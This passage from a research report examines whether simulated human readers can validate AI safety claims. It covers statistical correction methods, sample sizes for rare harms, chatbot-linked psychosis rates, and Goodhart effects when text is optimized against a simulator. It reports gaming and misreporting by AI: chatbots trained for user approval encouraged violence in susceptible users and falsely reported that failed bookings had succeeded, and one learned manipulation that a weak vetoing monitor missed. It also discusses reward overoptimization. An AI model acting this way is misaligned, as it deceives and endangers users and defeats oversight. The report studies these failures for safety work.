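human average + λ × (simulated average of the N others − simulated average of the n real patients)

A weight of 0 ignores the simulator, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The expression in brackets has an expected value of zero, so no fixed weight introduces bias. When N is very large, the best weight is the covariance of the real and simulated ratings divided by the variance of the simulated ones. With the best weight for any N, the variance becomes

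σ² × [(1 − r²)/n + r²/(n + N)]

The simulator can predict a share r² of the variation in people's answers, and extra simulated answers reduce only the uncertainty from that share. Reducing the rest takes more people. With n people and unlimited simulated answers, the variance of the estimated mean is (1 − r²)σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of people's answers. Without a simulator, it would take n/(1 − r²) people to get the same variance, and this number of people is called the effective sample size.

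| Correlation r | What 1,000 people are worth | People needed to match 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | about 1,040 | 960 |
| 0.50 | about 1,330 | 750 |
| 0.80 | about 2,780 | 360 |
| 0.95 | about 10,260 | 98 |

The correlation in the first row is close to the average for digital twins in the Columbia mega-study. A developer who used such twins would save 40 interviews in every 1,000.

Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote that the tuned intervals "always improve" on those from human data alone, but their proof concerns very large samples. In a small sample, the developer has to estimate λ from the same few people, which adds error to an already uncertain average. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed answers, the tuned method beats the human average only if r is greater than 1/√(n − 2). When r is 0.20, the method needs more than 27 people,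 and with fewer the developer would do better to ignore the simulator.

Mani and colleagues also found that intervals tend to be too narrow when researchers use the same people to choose λ and to calculate the estimate. In a safety case, this would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The usual remedy is to choose λ on half of the people, apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. For normally distributed answers, splitting the sample this way raises the minimum to more than 54 people when r is 0.20.

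### Gains on real data

Behavioral researchers have begun to use PPI with language models. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, propose experiments that treat human responses as the gold standard and a language model's predictions as "potentially informative observations". They also show how to divide a budget between human participants and predictions, which are cheaper but less informative.

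Their main demonstration combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The effective sample size rose to 11,275 at most, a gain of about 13%. By the variance formula above, this gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. At that correlation, even unlimited simulated decisions would have raised the effective sample size only to about 11,400.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the method with only 100 human answers per question. They used four fairly small language models to estimate Americans' average calorie intake, how people compare their standard of living with their parents', and how they rate the Supreme Court's political neutrality. The simulated answers alone missed the true averages by 35% to 86%, depending on how the researchers prompted or fine-tuned the models. The tuned correction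 reduced the error to 3% to 5%.

Most of this improvement came from the 100 people. With λ fixed at 1, adding the simulated answers made the estimates less precise, on average only as precise as estimates from 57 to 68 people alone. With λ tuned, they were as precise as estimates from 101 to 107 people on average, and from 114 in the best case. Krsteski and colleagues also found that, for a fixed number of human answers, using most of them for the correction gave better estimates than using them all to fine-tune the model.

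Wei and Zhu (2026) ran a larger test in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, with 83 outcomes from two long-running American surveys, one of opinions and one of health. They took the extra cases from a census survey that records people's demographics but not these outcomes. Conventional machine-learning models trained on survey answers raised the effective sample size for averages by about 7% to 12%. Language models also helped, but less. Gains were generally larger for health than for opinions, which is mildly encouraging for the medicine example. Gains were smaller for estimates of how an outcome relates to a person's characteristics than for overall averages.

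An assistant's developer often cares about the effect of a message, which is the difference in average response between people who read it and people who didn't. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka extend the mixed design to experiments that measure such effects. Their software package, *mixedsubjects* (2026), includes seven ways to estimate an effect from combined human and simulated data.

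*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why the gains have been modest. Language models still predict individuals poorly, people give different answers to the same question on different days, and the statistical methods don't yet use the data as efficiently as they could. Better models would help with the first, but no model can predict the part of an answer that changes from day to day for no discernible reason.

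### What a simulator is worth on its own

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, address the case in which nobody has answered the new question yet. They want a confidence interval for the human average from simulated answers alone, so they have to decide how many to generate. Suppose 40% of people would say yes to a question, but 60% of simulated respondents do. Six simulated answers give an interval too wide to be useful, while 18 or more give a narrow interval centered near 60%, which excludes the true value of 40%.

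Huang and colleagues choose the number of simulated answers by testing on similar questions that people have already answered. For each possible number, they build an interval for every old question and count how many intervals miss the real average. They choose the largest number for which misses are rare. After adjusting for how much they widened the intervals, they use this number to estimate how many people's answers would be as informative as the model. They compare the model to a call center with that many people inside, where someone who calls a thousand times keeps reaching the same few people.

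On 385 opinion questions, GPT-4o did best of eight models and was worth about 58 people. A poll of that size has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the task was to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, every model was worth about 20 people or fewer. The newest model tested was GPT-5 mini, so current models may do better.

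This number can't simply be added to the size of a human sample. A simulator that rated every patient's worry exactly three points too low would be worth very few people on its own, because its average would be badly wrong. In PPI the same simulator would be nearly perfect, because the correction removes a constant error and the correlation is 1. A simulator could also get every average right and add nothing to a human sample, because its ratings didn't track the differences between patients.

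### Resemblance is not calibration

Hullman and colleagues contrast statistical calibration, which includes PPI, with what they call heuristic validation, in which researchers show that a simulator resembles people on some tasks and then trust it on related ones without correcting its output. As an ambitious example, Hullman and colleagues cite the claim that Centaur can simulate any experiment that can be described in words. The Columbia twins showed the default effect in the classic test but not in a new version, which illustrates the risk of heuristic validation.

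Even a highly accurate simulator can bias a result if its errors correlate with the variable under study. Suppose a simulator overstates worry by 0.3 points among patients who read a warning and understates it by 0.3 among those who didn't. Its average error is zero, but it overstates the effect of the warning by 0.6 points. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a language model's labels were 90% accurate. When the researchers used the labels in a regression as if they were human data, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

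Hullman and colleagues accept heuristic validation for exploratory work and recommend calibration for confirming a result. But they ask whether researchers still need the simulator once they have collected enough human answers to estimate its bias. At a correlation of 0.20, the researchers barely need it. At 0.80, a developer would need 640 fewer patients out of every 1,000, which matters if each patient has to read a message that may frighten them.

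### Limits for a safety case

PPI corrects an estimate but does not change the simulator. Krsteski and colleagues note that the guarantee covers the corrected estimate but not the generated responses. If a simulator gets the average right but is wrong about every patient, the expected correction is zero. PPI therefore puts no limit on the model gap ε that the transfer bound depends on.

The guarantee also covers only the population and texts the developer sampled. If the developer draws real conversations at random, the guarantee applies to the average over conversations of that kind, and an alarming message that is rarely sent would barely change that average. For a message that no real patient has read, the developer has no measured error to add to the simulator's prediction. A verifier that searches through possible messages would therefore rely on the uncorrected simulator for nearly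 all of them.

Each new question needs its own human answers. A correction measured for worry doesn't apply to trust, and one measured for last month's assistant may not apply to this month's. The developer could calculate separate corrections for narrower groups, but that quickly requires many more people. With 50 types of message, 20 types of patient and 100 people for each combination, the study would need 100,000 people. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) presents a way to divide a fixed number of human answers among several questions before collecting any. This makes better use of the answers, but the developer still needs to collect them.

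Huang and colleagues' method relies on old questions instead of collecting new answers, but its 95% guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over questions. About one interval in 20 may miss the human average, with no sign of which one. The method also assumes that questions are drawn at random, as does Lin, Wang and Iyengar's estimate of the gap, but an assistant's messages are not drawn at random.

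All these methods work best for quantities like average worry, which every patient in the sample helps to measure. Wrongful stopping is so rare under the medicine specification that a sample of 1,000 patients could easily contain no cases.

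## Can a simulator be validated on rare harmful responses?

A study that finds no harm in 1,000 patients still limits how common the harm can be. If each person comes to harm independently with probability p, the chance that none of n people does is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report series of operations without complications. For 1,000 patients the limit is 3 in 1,000, three times what the medicine specification allows. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 people with no cases.

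The responses that matter most for safety are the ones with the least data. An assistant that harmed one reader in ten would be easy to study, but its developer would soon fix or withdraw it. The harms that remain are too rare to show up in ordinary testing, and a stricter specification makes them even rarer.

An assistant also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate of harm is 1 in a million, a study of 300,000 people has a 26% chance of finding at least one case. A single case raises the upper bound on the estimated rate to about 1.6 in 100,000, so the assistant fails.

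Comparing two rates takes even more people. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new wording raises the risk of harm from p₁ to p₂. The usual approximation for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000, n is about 235,000. The researcher would be comparing roughly 24 cases in one group with 47 in the other.

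| Aim | People needed |
|---|---|
| Show that a rate is below 1 in 1,000, if no harm occurs | 3,000 |
| Show that a rate is below 1 in 100,000, if no harm occurs | 300,000 |
| Detect a doubling from 1 to 2 in 100 | 2,300 in each group |
| Detect a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 in each group |
| Measure a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 10% | 3.8 million |

The last row comes closest to validating a simulator, since it would show whether a simulated probability of 1 in 10,000 is roughly right. But it covers only one kind of message, and the transfer bound needs a limit that holds for all kinds.

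*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism in the rule of three compounds when people combine its results. Suppose a different group of 3,000 people reads each of twenty kinds of message, and nobody comes to harm. Adding the twenty upper limits on risk gives 20 in 1,000 for a conversation that contains all twenty kinds, but if the risks were really that high, the study should have found about 60 cases. If the risks are independent, a joint calculation gives a limit of 1 in 1,000 for the whole conversation, though the study still needs 60,000 people.

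### Reported rates of distress

Large chatbot services have enough users for rare events to happen every day. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what percentage of users show signs of distress in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* pointed out that the small percentages therefore amount to millions of people.

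Later figures come from hospitals. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They looked for AI-related words in the records of people with a psychotic disorder, read the matching notes, and found 28 patients whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis. A Danish team did a similar search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients (PsyPost, *AI and mental health*) and found 38 whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences (The Wall Street Journal, *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors*).

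| Population | Event | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users in one week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| ChatGPT users in one week | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| ChatGPT users in one week | Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| Vanderbilt patients, December 2022 to April 2026 | Notes linking chatbot use to worse psychosis | 0.013% |
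| Danish patients, September 2022 to June 2025 | Notes of potentially harmful chatbot use | 0.07% |

Even the more common of these events are rare by the standards of a psychology experiment. A study of 1,000 typical ChatGPT users would include, on average, fewer than one person with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 34,000 users in each group.

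The figures are also hard to compare. Bergson and colleagues say that their 0.013% converges with OpenAI's estimates, which include possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages. But their figure is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of messages, so the similarity is probably a coincidence.

Detector errors add another uncertainty. Among 10,000 users, about 7 show signs of psychosis. A detector that catches 90% of such users and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 6 of the 7 and 100 other people, so the share it flags would be about fifteen times the true rate. OpenAI makes the same point about tests for rare diseases and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

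### Why the records don't show that the text caused harm

OpenAI's percentages describe what users write. Many of those users would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and some people turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. To measure the effect of ChatGPT's replies, researchers would need to know how the same people, or very similar ones, would have fared without them.

Coincidence alone would produce many apparent cases of psychosis caused by AI. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites a RAND finding that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, and notes that psychosis most often begins at these ages. If 300 in a million people that age had a first psychotic episode in a year and AI had no effect, about 66 of the 300 would still have asked an AI for such advice.

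Individual cases often have several possible causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice, but its title also identifies substance use as a cause. In the Vanderbilt study, chatbots amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and set off new ones in 3 previously healthy patients. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that such reports can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

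The increase in recorded cases over time is also hard to interpret. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who worked on the Danish study, told Neuroscience News that part of it probably reflects greater awareness among staff. He also thinks that many more cases go undetected. The recorded rate could be higher than the actual rate of harm caused by chatbots, because it includes coincidences, or lower, because clinicians miss cases.

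### Studying more of the vulnerable readers

Importance sampling can reduce the number of people a study needs. Researchers deliberately include more of the people who are likely to come to harm, then give each of them less weight to match their share of the population. If a share w of patients is vulnerable and has a risk p₁, while the rest have a risk p₂, the overall risk is

wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂

and researchers can estimate p₁ and p₂ from separate samples of any size.

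Oversampling vulnerable patients reduces the sample size needed, and the reduction is larger when the harm is concentrated among them. Suppose 1% of patients are vulnerable and 1 in 100 of them wrongly stops taking the medicine, compared with one in a million of the rest. The overall risk is about 1 in 10,000. Drawing half of the sample from the vulnerable group gives the same precision as random sampling with about 4% as many people. Now suppose the risk is 1 in 200 for vulnerable patients and 1 in 20,000 for the rest. The overall risk is again about 1 in 10,000, but half of the harm occurs among the 99% of patients not considered vulnerable. The best design then draws 9% of the sample from the vulnerable group and requires about 60% as many people as random sampling for the same precision.

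A developer doesn't know beforehand which case applies. The weights also require knowing how many vulnerable people use the assistant. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes tests built around conversations that earlier models handled badly, and states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such tests find failures efficiently, but without weights their results can't be converted into a rate for ordinary use. With real participants, this method puts the people most likely to be hurt at risk. Using a simulator avoids that risk, but measures only how often simulated people come to harm.

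### Simulated patients and clinical realism

Researchers have tried to make simulated vulnerable people realistic enough to replace real ones. In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to expand 516 published psychotherapy cases into 3,096 patient profiles. One language model, the Observer, turns each profile into a network of causes. For example, anxiety may lead a patient to avoid talking about a problem, which increases isolation and then anxiety. Another model, the Actor, plays the patient. During training, the Observer tries to reconstruct the network from the Actor's conversations, and the Actor learns to produce conversations that make the reconstruction more accurate. Li and colleagues also marked some links in each network as initially hidden, because real patients may not recognize or mention them at first.

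Thirty mental health professionals and trainees each wrote a patient profile and interviewed four simulators for 15 minutes apiece. SimAI scored 4.60 out of 5 for authenticity, the highest of the four. One evaluator praised short replies such as "Numb" and "Not sure" from a severely depressed patient. SimAI scored lower than the best rival on staying in role (3.87 against 4.47), possibly because its patients behaved in more varied ways.

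Li and colleagues then ran long conversations between 42 simulated users and three AI models. GPT-4o showed the highest risk, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and then Claude Opus 4.5. This is a useful comparison of how the models reply to difficult users, though Li and colleagues say the comparison depends on the simulator's clinical validity and range of behavior.

A clinician's rating of realism gives almost no information about probabilities. Suppose two simulators produce equally convincing patients, but 1 patient in 500 wrongly stops a medicine in the first and 1 in 50,000 does in the second. Thirty interviews with the first simulator's patients would have only a 6% chance of including at least one who wrongly stops. Clinicians would probably give both simulators the same high score, although only the second meets the specification.

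SimAI's training doesn't correct the probabilities either. It rewards conversations that fit a given patient's network, and published case reports don't show how common each kind of patient is. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither the reconstruction scores nor the clinicians' ratings establish that the networks match what drives real patients. SimAI is better suited to suggesting members of a set-valued model, since realistic, varied patients can reveal reactions that a modeler forgot to include. The set may still miss reactions that never appeared in the 516 cases.

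### Rebuilding documented cases

Another approach builds scenarios from reported cases of harm. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) collected 18 real cases, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 labeled what the chatbot had done in each case and what had followed. It then wrote five new scenarios per case for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, 2,160 in all. In one case, a man became attached to a chatbot character and turned violent when he believed the company had killed it. In a scenario based on this case, a teenager argues about limits on screen use while the chatbot encourages the teenager's resentment.

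GPT-5 also wrote the user's side of each conversation, following clinical descriptions of how the condition develops. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues fed these messages to GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 and Euryale, a model popular for role-play, producing 157,054 turns. GPT-5-mini then judged whether each reply made harm more or less likely. Excluding the opening messages, it rated 37% of replies as making the situation worse, 53% as improving it and 10% as doing neither.

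The 37% depends on which models were tested, since Euryale wrote 41% of the harmful replies and GPT-5 only 8.5%. The judge was also told how the scenario was expected to end, which may have made some replies look worse. More importantly, the user's messages were fixed in advance, so the simulated person deteriorated as scripted even after an excellent reply. The study tests what chatbots write to people in trouble but doesn't measure how a reply affects its reader, so the 37% is not the chance that a chatbot harms someone.

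Expanding 18 cases into 2,160 scenarios doesn't add evidence about how often harm occurs. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that many incidents go unreported, and their collection doesn't include people who had similar conversations and weren't harmed. The results are more useful for deciding what to monitor. More than half of the harmful replies came in the first two stages of a crisis, when the signs were still indirect. In one scenario, Gemma praised a user for setting bills to autopay and labeling a folder for a niece, missing that these could be preparations for suicide.

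### Measuring the assistant's replies

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, by Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), defines eight chatbot behaviors that might plausibly contribute to psychological harm, and does not estimate the harm itself. A chatbot can claim to have consciousness, human experience, a body or emotions. It can also ask users to stay for its own sake, present itself as a substitute for human relationships, promise to agree with everything, or help users violate someone's privacy.

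To build detectors, they generated 47,062 AI replies and had language models label them for the eight behaviors. In their best detector, a simple classifier screens every reply and a language model checks the suspicious ones. On replies labeled by a person, its average precision was 0.86 (about 86% of its flags were correct) and its recall was 0.76 (it found about 76% of the real instances). It flagged 1.5% of 10,066 replies sampled from ordinary conversations and 14.9% of replies in conversations from people with delusion-related chatbot use. In the latter conversations, when the detector found a behavior in one reply, that behavior was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to appear in the next.

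These behaviors are common enough that researchers can get a large enough sample by counting them instead of measuring harm. Akpinar and colleagues say that detecting a behavior isn't evidence of harm, and they leave the link to users' outcomes for future work. Establishing that link requires samples as large as before. If one of these behaviors doubled a user's risk from 1 to 2 in 10,000 and 1.5% of users encountered it, a service would need about 16 million users for 235,000 of them to encounter it. Several companies have that many users, but they don't know what happens to those users afterward.

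For a verifier, the eight behaviors are close to rules about wording. They have the same limit, because the accurate message about muscle pain contains none of them.

### Experiments, updates and incident reports

A randomized experiment would separate the effect of a text from everything else in a reader's life. But if researchers gave 235,000 people a text that doubled a risk of 1 in 10,000, they would cause about 24 additional cases of serious harm, and they could not detect the effect without causing such cases. Li and colleagues cite potential harm, ethical constraints and privacy among the reasons for simulating vulnerable people. The professionals in their study talked only to simulated patients.

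Experiments on milder and more common effects are easier to justify. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people may precede a crisis. Detecting an increase in such an effect from 1 to 2 in 100 people takes only 2,300 people per group, and researchers could stop the study if participants began to deteriorate. They would still have to find out how often these early signs lead to serious harm.

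Natural experiments use changes that happen anyway, such as a company replacing one model with another. The Vanderbilt data contain a crude example. Of the 28 cases, 24 appeared in notes written after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, a model known for flattering users. If the cases had been spread evenly over the study period, about 16 would have fallen after that date. But chatbot use and clinicians' awareness were growing over that period too, and Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish causation.

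A company could get a much better comparison by giving an update to randomly chosen users first. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. If it had released the update to a random half of its users a few months early, researchers could have checked whether that half had fewer psychiatric emergencies, provided that users agreed to have their accounts linked to medical records. Researchers could also have run a simulator on both versions and checked whether it predicted the difference in emergencies. This would test the simulator on rare harm, but only its average prediction over the messages that the two versions sent.

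Incident reports can't show how often a harmful reaction occurs, but one well-documented case can show that the reaction belongs in a set-valued model. If a simulator never produces that reaction when given the same conversation, it is missing a possible response. Chat logs make this test possible. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that will compare patients' logs with their treatment records. To estimate a probability from such logs, researchers would also need logs from similar people who read similar messages and came to no harm.

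## What happens when an AI's text is optimized against a simulator?

Researchers usually validate a simulator on texts chosen without its help. If a developer then uses it to decide what an assistant sends, the mix of texts changes. Choosing the drafts with the lowest predicted harm favors both harmless drafts and drafts whose harm the simulator underestimates. The result is a Goodhart effect, in which the simulator's predictions are too optimistic for the chosen drafts, even if they were accurate on average before selection.

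A developer can optimize text against a simulator in two ways. In filtering, the assistant writes several drafts, the simulator predicts the reaction to each, and the assistant sends the one with the lowest predicted harm. In training, the assistant holds many conversations with simulated patients, a program scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. Training can go further than filtering, because after many rounds the assistant may write texts it would almost never have produced before.

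### The best of 1,000 drafts

Suppose each draft has a true level of harm, such as the average worry it causes, and the simulator's prediction equals the true harm plus an error. Harm and error are independent and normally distributed, each with standard deviation σ. The predictions then have a standard deviation of √2 σ and a correlation of 0.71 with the true harm, far higher than the digital twins achieved.

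The lowest of 1,000 normally distributed values lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations below the mean. The chosen draft's predicted harm is therefore 3.24 × 1.41σ, or 4.58σ, below average. Harm and error contribute equally to the variation in the predictions, so on average they contribute equally to an extreme one. The draft's true harm is only 2.29σ below average, and the rest of the predicted improvement is error. In general, the real share of the improvement is

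Var(harm) / (Var(harm) + Var(error))

| Number of drafts | Predicted improvement | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18σ | 1.09σ |
| 1,000 | 4.58σ | 2.29σ |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88σ | 3.44σ |

Choosing from more drafts still helps in this example, but it also increases the overestimate. Checking the simulator on randomly chosen drafts wouldn't reveal the problem, because its average error on those is zero. For the same reason, prediction-powered inference based on random drafts would leave the prediction unchanged. A developer who knew both variances could halve the predicted improvement, but this works only if extreme errors also follow the normal curve, and there is the least data on those.

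### Errors with heavy tails

Now suppose the simulator also misreads five of the 1,000 drafts, perhaps because of a double negative, and predicts harm 10σ lower for them than it otherwise would. Its predictions for the other 995 are no worse than before. The draft with the lowest predicted harm will almost certainly be one of the five. On average, its predicted improvement is 11.6σ and its real improvement is 0.8σ, about 7% of the prediction.

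Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general result about errors with heavy tails, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. A very large sum of independent heavy-tailed values usually results from one huge value. If a text's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the quality's, an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error. As the score required for selection rises, the selected texts' average quality therefore falls back to that of unselected texts. If the errors are independent and their tails are light enough, average quality keeps rising, provided it has no upper limit.

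Developers often try to prevent such failures by limiting how far training moves an assistant from its original behavior, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail when errors have heavy tails. Suppose the original assistant sends texts that score above t with probability 1/t³, and training raises this to 1/t while leaving everything else nearly unchanged. The average score rises by about 1 or more, however large t is, but the divergence is only about (2 ln t − 1)/t. For t = 1,000, the divergence is 0.013, which is tiny by the usual standards, and about one message in a thousand is bizarre.

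The two reward models tested, which predict how much people will like a text, showed mostly light tails. A predicted probability of harm can't have a heavy tail, because it lies between 0 and 1. This bound rules out infinite scores, but a message can still have a predicted risk of zero and a real risk of 1 in 50.

Light tails aren't enough if the size of the error depends on the text. In one of their examples, the error is large for texts of middling quality and zero for very good and very bad ones. The highest scores all go to middling texts, so the real gain can't exceed one standard deviation. A simulator of patients could easily have this pattern, with small errors on plainly harmless messages and large ones on ambiguous messages about side effects.

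### Reward-model overoptimization

The best-known measurements of the effect come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied reward models. These resemble very simple reader models whose only output is approval. Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold standard". They trained smaller models on its choices between pairs of answers, optimized answers against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

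The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For choosing the best of n answers, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at d = α/β. The divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

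Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because with those the true score always rises with the predicted one. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when answers are far too long. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. The size of the model being optimized made little difference, though they tried only two sizes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a later result for methods that train directly on preferences, in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one.

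Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In their theory and experiments, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the limit on KL divergence. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the range they tested, would raise it by only 40%. The formula also implies that the number of drafts to choose from should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also used a large reward model in place of people, so neither study measured the further gap between the gold model and human judgment.

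### Training for users' approval

An accurate simulator doesn't help if the developer trains the AI to get the wrong response from it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model, to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, users described harmful urges to a therapy chatbot, and in another they asked for help with a booking that was bound to fail. Within a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot encouraged violence and drug use, and the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

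Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. These users' background information suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behavior in them and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. It scored the same on standard tests of flattery and toxicity as it had before training.

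The study used simulated users whose responses the researchers chose, so it can't show how common such users are. But training can go wrong even when the simulated feedback is accurate, since some real people probably do reward a chatbot for telling them what they want to hear. In the medicine example, an assistant trained for patients' approval might learn to agree with the few who want to stop, and a test on a typical patient would miss it.

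### Do the gains carry over to people?

Simulated users are generally easier to satisfy than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start, seldom objected when the customer-service agent made a mistake, and rated the agent too kindly. On an index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while one group of people measured against another scored 92.7.

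Newer models have the same problem. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded with 63.6% of real users on this benchmark, but with 82.4% to 84.4% of users simulated by three leading models. A developer relying on those simulators would have estimated a failure rate of about 17% when the true rate was 36%.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of training in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on what people had written to chatbots. 283 participants then compared the resulting assistants on writing tasks.

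| Simulator used in training | Score with that simulator, before and after training | How often people preferred the trained assistant to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Model told to play a user | 68.5 → 88.5 | 50.6% |
| Model fine-tuned on human messages | 60.9 → 82.5 | 58.1% |

Both assistants improved by 20 points or more in simulation, but people could hardly tell the first from the untrained original. The second was modestly better. On a benchmark built from real conversations, a larger fine-tuned simulator improved the assistant further, but a larger role-playing one did not.

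M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They trained an assistant to ask useful questions before generating an image. The simulated user had a full description of the intended image and answered only what the assistant asked. The reward was the share of missing details that the assistant recovered. With simulated users who answered every question, training raised this share from 28% to 78%. In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained assistant asked fewer questions and helped participants match a target image more closely.

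The gain probably carried over because the simulated user only had to look up facts in a description, and the developers could check whether the assistant had found them. Simulating the worried patient means predicting fear and trust, and there is no description to look those up in. The developers did have to guess at human behavior when they made some simulated users lose patience, and training on those users brought no clear benefit.

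Simulators can also rank methods in the wrong order. *DiPS* (2026) compares ways for an AI to persuade residents to evacuate. Its own method of adapting to each resident did worse in simulation but worked well with human participants, so a developer who relied on the simulator would have discarded it. Many papers never check their simulated results against human participants. In *Mind2Dialogue*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained assistants on conversations generated from simulated beliefs and goals. They report gains of 26.6 to 40.9 percentage points in following users' preferences, but they measured these gains on a benchmark rather than with human participants.

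### A verifier also selects

A verifier that only accepts or rejects drafts can have the same effect as a program that searches for the best score if the assistant can keep submitting drafts. Suppose a patient asks whether muscle pain means permanent damage, and every honest answer has a simulated risk above the limit. One draft in 1,000 passes, and only because the simulator underestimates its risk. If the assistant turns to a pharmacist after one rejection, the patient will almost never see such a draft. If it can try 1,000 drafts, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass. Every message the verifier accepts in this case is a mistake, even though it wrongly accepts only 0.1% of drafts.

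The certificates for those messages are still correct about the simulator, and the transfer bound still holds because it already allows for the worst-case model gap.

Training an assistant on the verifier's decisions selects for text the verifier accepts, just as the retries do. Williams and colleagues tried something close to this by having GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before the assistant learned from them. The vetoes reduced harmful behavior in several settings. In the booking task, they stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning their choice of destination. The vetoes had favored this kind of manipulation because GPT-4o-mini was bad at detecting it.

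Developers can weaken this selection by allowing few retries and keeping the verifier's decisions out of training. They can't remove it, because they will probably revise an assistant whose messages the verifier keeps rejecting.

### Remedies

Using several simulators helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. The table shows the effect of averaging the predictions of five simulators, each as accurate as the original one, in the earlier example of choosing among 1,000 drafts.

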